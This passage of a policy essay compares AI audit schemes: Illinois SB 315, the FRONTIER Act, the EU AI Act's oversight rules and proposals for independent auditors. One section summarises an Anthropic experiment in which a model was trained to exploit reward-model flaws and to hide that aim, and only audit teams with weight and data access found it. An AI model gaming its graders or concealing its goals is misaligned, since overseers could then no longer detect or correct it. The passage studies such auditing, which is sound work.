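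A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first penalty is 0.2% of that revenue. A bad report does not stop the developer from releasing a model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, has said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026), and Illinois provides few such tools.

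### The federal bill, the White House accord and California

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would give outside reviewers more influence. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. Its annual audit resembles the one in Illinois, but the bill would explicitly give auditors access to "personnel" and "systems" as well as materials (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). An auditor could interview the engineer who ran a test, or repeat the test.

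The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body with a federal licence. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the IVO would assess whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, and could look at unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could order the model suspended. Violating that order could cost up to $10 million a day.

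However, the bill's standard for safeguards is weak, because it accepts them if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the model passes, even if a $1 million safeguard would halve the risk. The rule common in safety-critical industries would require the developer to add the safeguard, because its cost is not grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An IVO would also have to estimate the probability of catastrophe somehow, and small differences in that estimate could reverse the verdict.

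| Scheme | Companies covered | What the outsider judges | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Whether the developer follows its framework and the rest of Section 10 | Any competent third party without a financial interest |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Over 10²⁶ operations, $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Whether the developer follows its framework | Any competent third party without a financial interest |
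| FRONTIER Act, verification | Over 10²⁶ operations, $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Whether the safeguards are good enough | A licensed IVO |

The bill may change considerably. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing their own audit duties, and Trahan's office names the Illinois law among the bill's targets. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, according to *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). The new version would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take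 Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that two of the three speakers at a December panel doubted Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

For now, the only nationwide commitment is the White House accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that dislikes its auditor's questions can end the arrangement.

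California legislators have proposed two other approaches. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let developers volunteer to have their AI models certified by private bodies that the attorney general designated. In return, a developer could use the certificate as a defence if someone sued over an injury the model had caused. AB 1405, introduced the same year, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out any AI audit required by state law, and would let the public report auditors' misconduct. Enrolment would make auditors easier to trace but would not test their competence.

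### Human oversight and self-assessment in the European Union

The American measures select developers by size, while the EU AI Act focuses on how AI is used. The Act treats AI as high-risk if, for example, it helps decide asylum claims or job applications, or serves as a safety component in a power grid. Many medical devices that contain AI are also high-risk under the Act. The Act does not apply to military systems, and it mostly leaves cars and aircraft to their own regulators.

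Article 14 requires providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, though trained physicians still followed wrong advice in the experiments described earlier.

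For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each would catch 30% of false matches independently, the two together would catch

1 − 0.7² = 51%.

In practice both would look at the same pair of photographs, so the true figure is probably lower.

The Act also requires a conformity assessment, which has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including Article 14. For nearly all the uses the Act lists, the provider's own staff check its quality management system and technical documentation, then sign a declaration. An outside body may have to take part for biometric systems, and it often does for medical devices under existing product law. A provider's self-assessment is not a safety audit in the usual sense, because nobody independent of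 the builders examines the evidence before the system is in use, though authorities can investigate later.

These duties were to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

### Can someone oversee what they cannot check?

A strict reading of Article 14 would keep a system off the market if its overseers could not recognise wrong outputs. That would probably rule out breast-screening software like that in the Swedish trial, since radiologists can't reliably tell which cancers such software has missed, even though screening with it seems to work at least as well as screening without it. On a loose reading, a provider could comply by adding a stop button and a paragraph about automation bias in the manual, even if the oversight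 did not work in practice.

The wording of Article 14 of the EU AI Act leaves room for oversight without verifying each output, because it refers to monitoring how a system operates and detecting unexpected performance. A hospital can oversee a sepsis alert system effectively even though no nurse can check an alert on the spot. It can count each month how many alerts were right and how many cases the system missed, and switch the system off if the figures get worse.

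This solution depends on someone eventually learning the right answer. Suppose software helps officials judge whether asylum seekers are telling the truth. An authority that deports someone whose story was true may never find out, so neither it nor its officials can count the errors. The provider could still test the system on old cases that later evidence settled, but those cases are not typical. The duty to oversee a system used this way can hardly be more than a formality, and a provider that assesses itself has little reason to admit that.

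### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion with very different amounts of evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much evidence supports an audit's conclusion. At higher levels, auditors see more and take less on trust. The column on what auditors could miss is an inference from the paper's descriptions of the levels.

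| Level | What auditors see | What they could still miss | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly what the company provides about a particular system | Problems the company leaves out, and risks elsewhere in the company | Yes, the peak of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and a broader view of the company, with less reliance on its statements | Records the company has hidden or altered | A near-term goal for leading companies |
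| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with few assumptions | A skilful deception | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out any deception that would matter | Mistakes that the company itself has not noticed | No |

The last row matters most when nobody can check a model's outputs. AAL-4 would protect the public against a dishonest company. But an honest company may also be wrong about what its model does, and complete access to its records will not reveal an error that nobody there has recognised.

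Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company, including its computing hardware, its management and the models it uses only internally. They also want each finding to lapse automatically once its assumptions no longer hold. This is a serious challenge to annual audits, because a report could be out of date months before the next one. Google DeepMind, for example, expected its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro to hold for successor models over about four months. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as safety culture, further reviews after every major release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring in between.

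An audit could satisfy the Illinois law and reach only AAL-1 or AAL-2. The law requires auditors to examine internal controls across the company, but they could do most of this using documents the company selects. If the report had to state its assurance level, readers would be less likely to mistake the audit for a more thorough one.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

A 2025 experiment at Anthropic gives some idea of how much deeper access helps auditors. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes how Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model a hidden aim and then asked teams of researchers to investigate it.

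The aim concerned reward models, programs that grade a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing flaws in these graders. One supposed flaw was that graders gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate made no sense. They then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws but not others. It also exploited the others, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores rather than just the specific habits it was trained on. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this aim.

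Four teams then had up to three days to look for worrying behaviour and its cause, without knowing how the researchers had trained the model. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts and read the answers. Only the three teams with more access found the hidden aim.

The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke the model into revealing itself, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. Someone who notices chocolate in a strange recipe can search the training data for "chocolate" and find a document that explains why it is there. The fourth team could see odd recipes but could not look up where they came from.

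This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only four teams. Even if access made no difference, a single failure would have had a one in four chance of falling on the team with the least access. The experiment also can't separate the value of the training data from that of the weights, since the same teams had both. Finding the aim may have been unusually easy because the invented documents spelled out the flaws. A model that picked up an unwanted aim by accident might have no such documents in its training data. The researchers did not include a harmless model, so we don't know how often a team would report an aim that wasn't there.

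Even so, the result should worry anyone who relies on the Illinois law. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own framework may not clearly need its training data, and a developer could argue that the data are not "reasonably necessary". Legislators could settle the question by explicitly letting auditors examine the data and weights.

### When the audited company pays

Access is of little use if the auditor would prefer not to find problems. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects independent AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms, which are chosen and paid by the companies they audit. Keller Scholl treats the history of finance as a warning in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*.

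His main example is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans into packages and paid the agencies to rate them. If an analyst thought a package did not deserve the top rating, AAA, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. The government certified the agencies, but any punishment for lax ratings would come years later and would not threaten their survival, while strict ratings lost them business immediately.

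The Illinois ban on fees that depend on the result does not solve this. An auditor with a fixed fee can still lose next year's contract. Suppose a lenient report keeps a client who pays $3 million a year for another five years, a gain *g* of $15 million. If leniency carries a 10% chance *c* of losing a business worth *L* = $60 million, the expected loss is only $6 million. Leniency pays whenever

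*g* > *c* × *L*.

With these made-up figures, honesty is more profitable only if the chance of losing the business exceeds 25%. Some auditors will be honest anyway, but a developer can look for one who is not.

Scholl adds that customers may not correct the problem. A building's buyer wants strict fire inspections because their own property would burn, but a company that buys an AI system may prefer a lenient verifier and more features, since much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on others.

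### The case for licensed private verifiers

Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI governance, supports the FRONTIER Act's IVOs and believes competition can improve audits. The government would set a single public standard and license several verifiers, which would compete to develop better methods. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved inadequate in practice. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a similar market for private regulators in 2023. According to Scholl, those regulators could impose meaningful penalties on developers, unlike Fathom's verifiers.

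Supporters are right that a fixed test written into law would soon be out of date, and that governments often lack the technical staff to run audits themselves. A licence also gives the state a power over bad auditors that Illinois does not have. But catastrophes are rare, so it is hard to judge a verifier by whether they happen. If a poorly checked developer had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, it would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without one. During those years, a careless verifier would look as good as a careful one and would probably charge less.

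Fathom's plan therefore needs a way to identify bad verifiers before a catastrophe happens. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report each year on whether IVOs are independent of the industry. These reports could expose financial ties, but they would not test the quality of the IVOs' work.

### Pooled fees and an auditor of auditors

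The most direct remedy is to stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and a public body would appoint each developer's auditor and pay them from that fund. Illinois already charges large developers a proportionate share of the state's cost of administering the Act, so legislators could extend that fee to cover audits.

Pollution auditing provides good evidence for such a change. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also had other engineers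 repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so the central fund may not account for the whole improvement. The repeated measurements worked because anyone with the right instrument can measure the smoke from the same chimney again, but no instrument measures whether a language model has a hidden aim. Independent payment should still make AI auditors more willing to report what they find, but it does not reveal which of them overlooked something.

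Scholl objects that assigning auditors at random would remove the competition meant to improve auditing methods. A public body could keep some competition by giving more work to auditors with better records, but it would need a fair way to compare them.

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which has inspected the auditors of American listed companies since the Enron scandal. The new body would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and people to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it has audited. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for companies to shop around for a favourable auditor.

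An accrediting body could test auditors as Anthropic tested its four teams, by giving them models with planted faults and some harmless models, then counting the faults they missed and the ones they reported that did not exist. It would need many such models, because an auditor who found 8 of 10 planted faults could have a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Real faults may be harder to find, but a firm that cannot find planted ones should not certify the largest developers' models.

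### How small the evaluators are

Auditors and any body that oversees them need experts, and the existing organisations in AI auditing are small. METR, whose staff investigated the OpenAI incident, announced in 2024 that it would receive about $17 million from donors through the Audacious Project. That is less than 0.2% of $10 billion, the level of AI spending at which the FRONTIER Act would start to require an IVO. *Fortune* reported in January 2026 that AVERI, the institute where Brundage works, had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff over two years. By comparison, the PCAOB had a budget of about $400 million in 2025, which it raises mainly through fees on listed companies.

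Evaluators funded by donations do not depend on companies' fees, but donors can have interests too. For example, Fathom, which campaigns for licensed verifiers, helps fund AVERI. Small evaluators also depend on companies for access, as Wijk and colleagues depended on OpenAI for an invitation and free use of its models. A common fund could pay for the computing, and a legal right of access would remove the need for an invitation.
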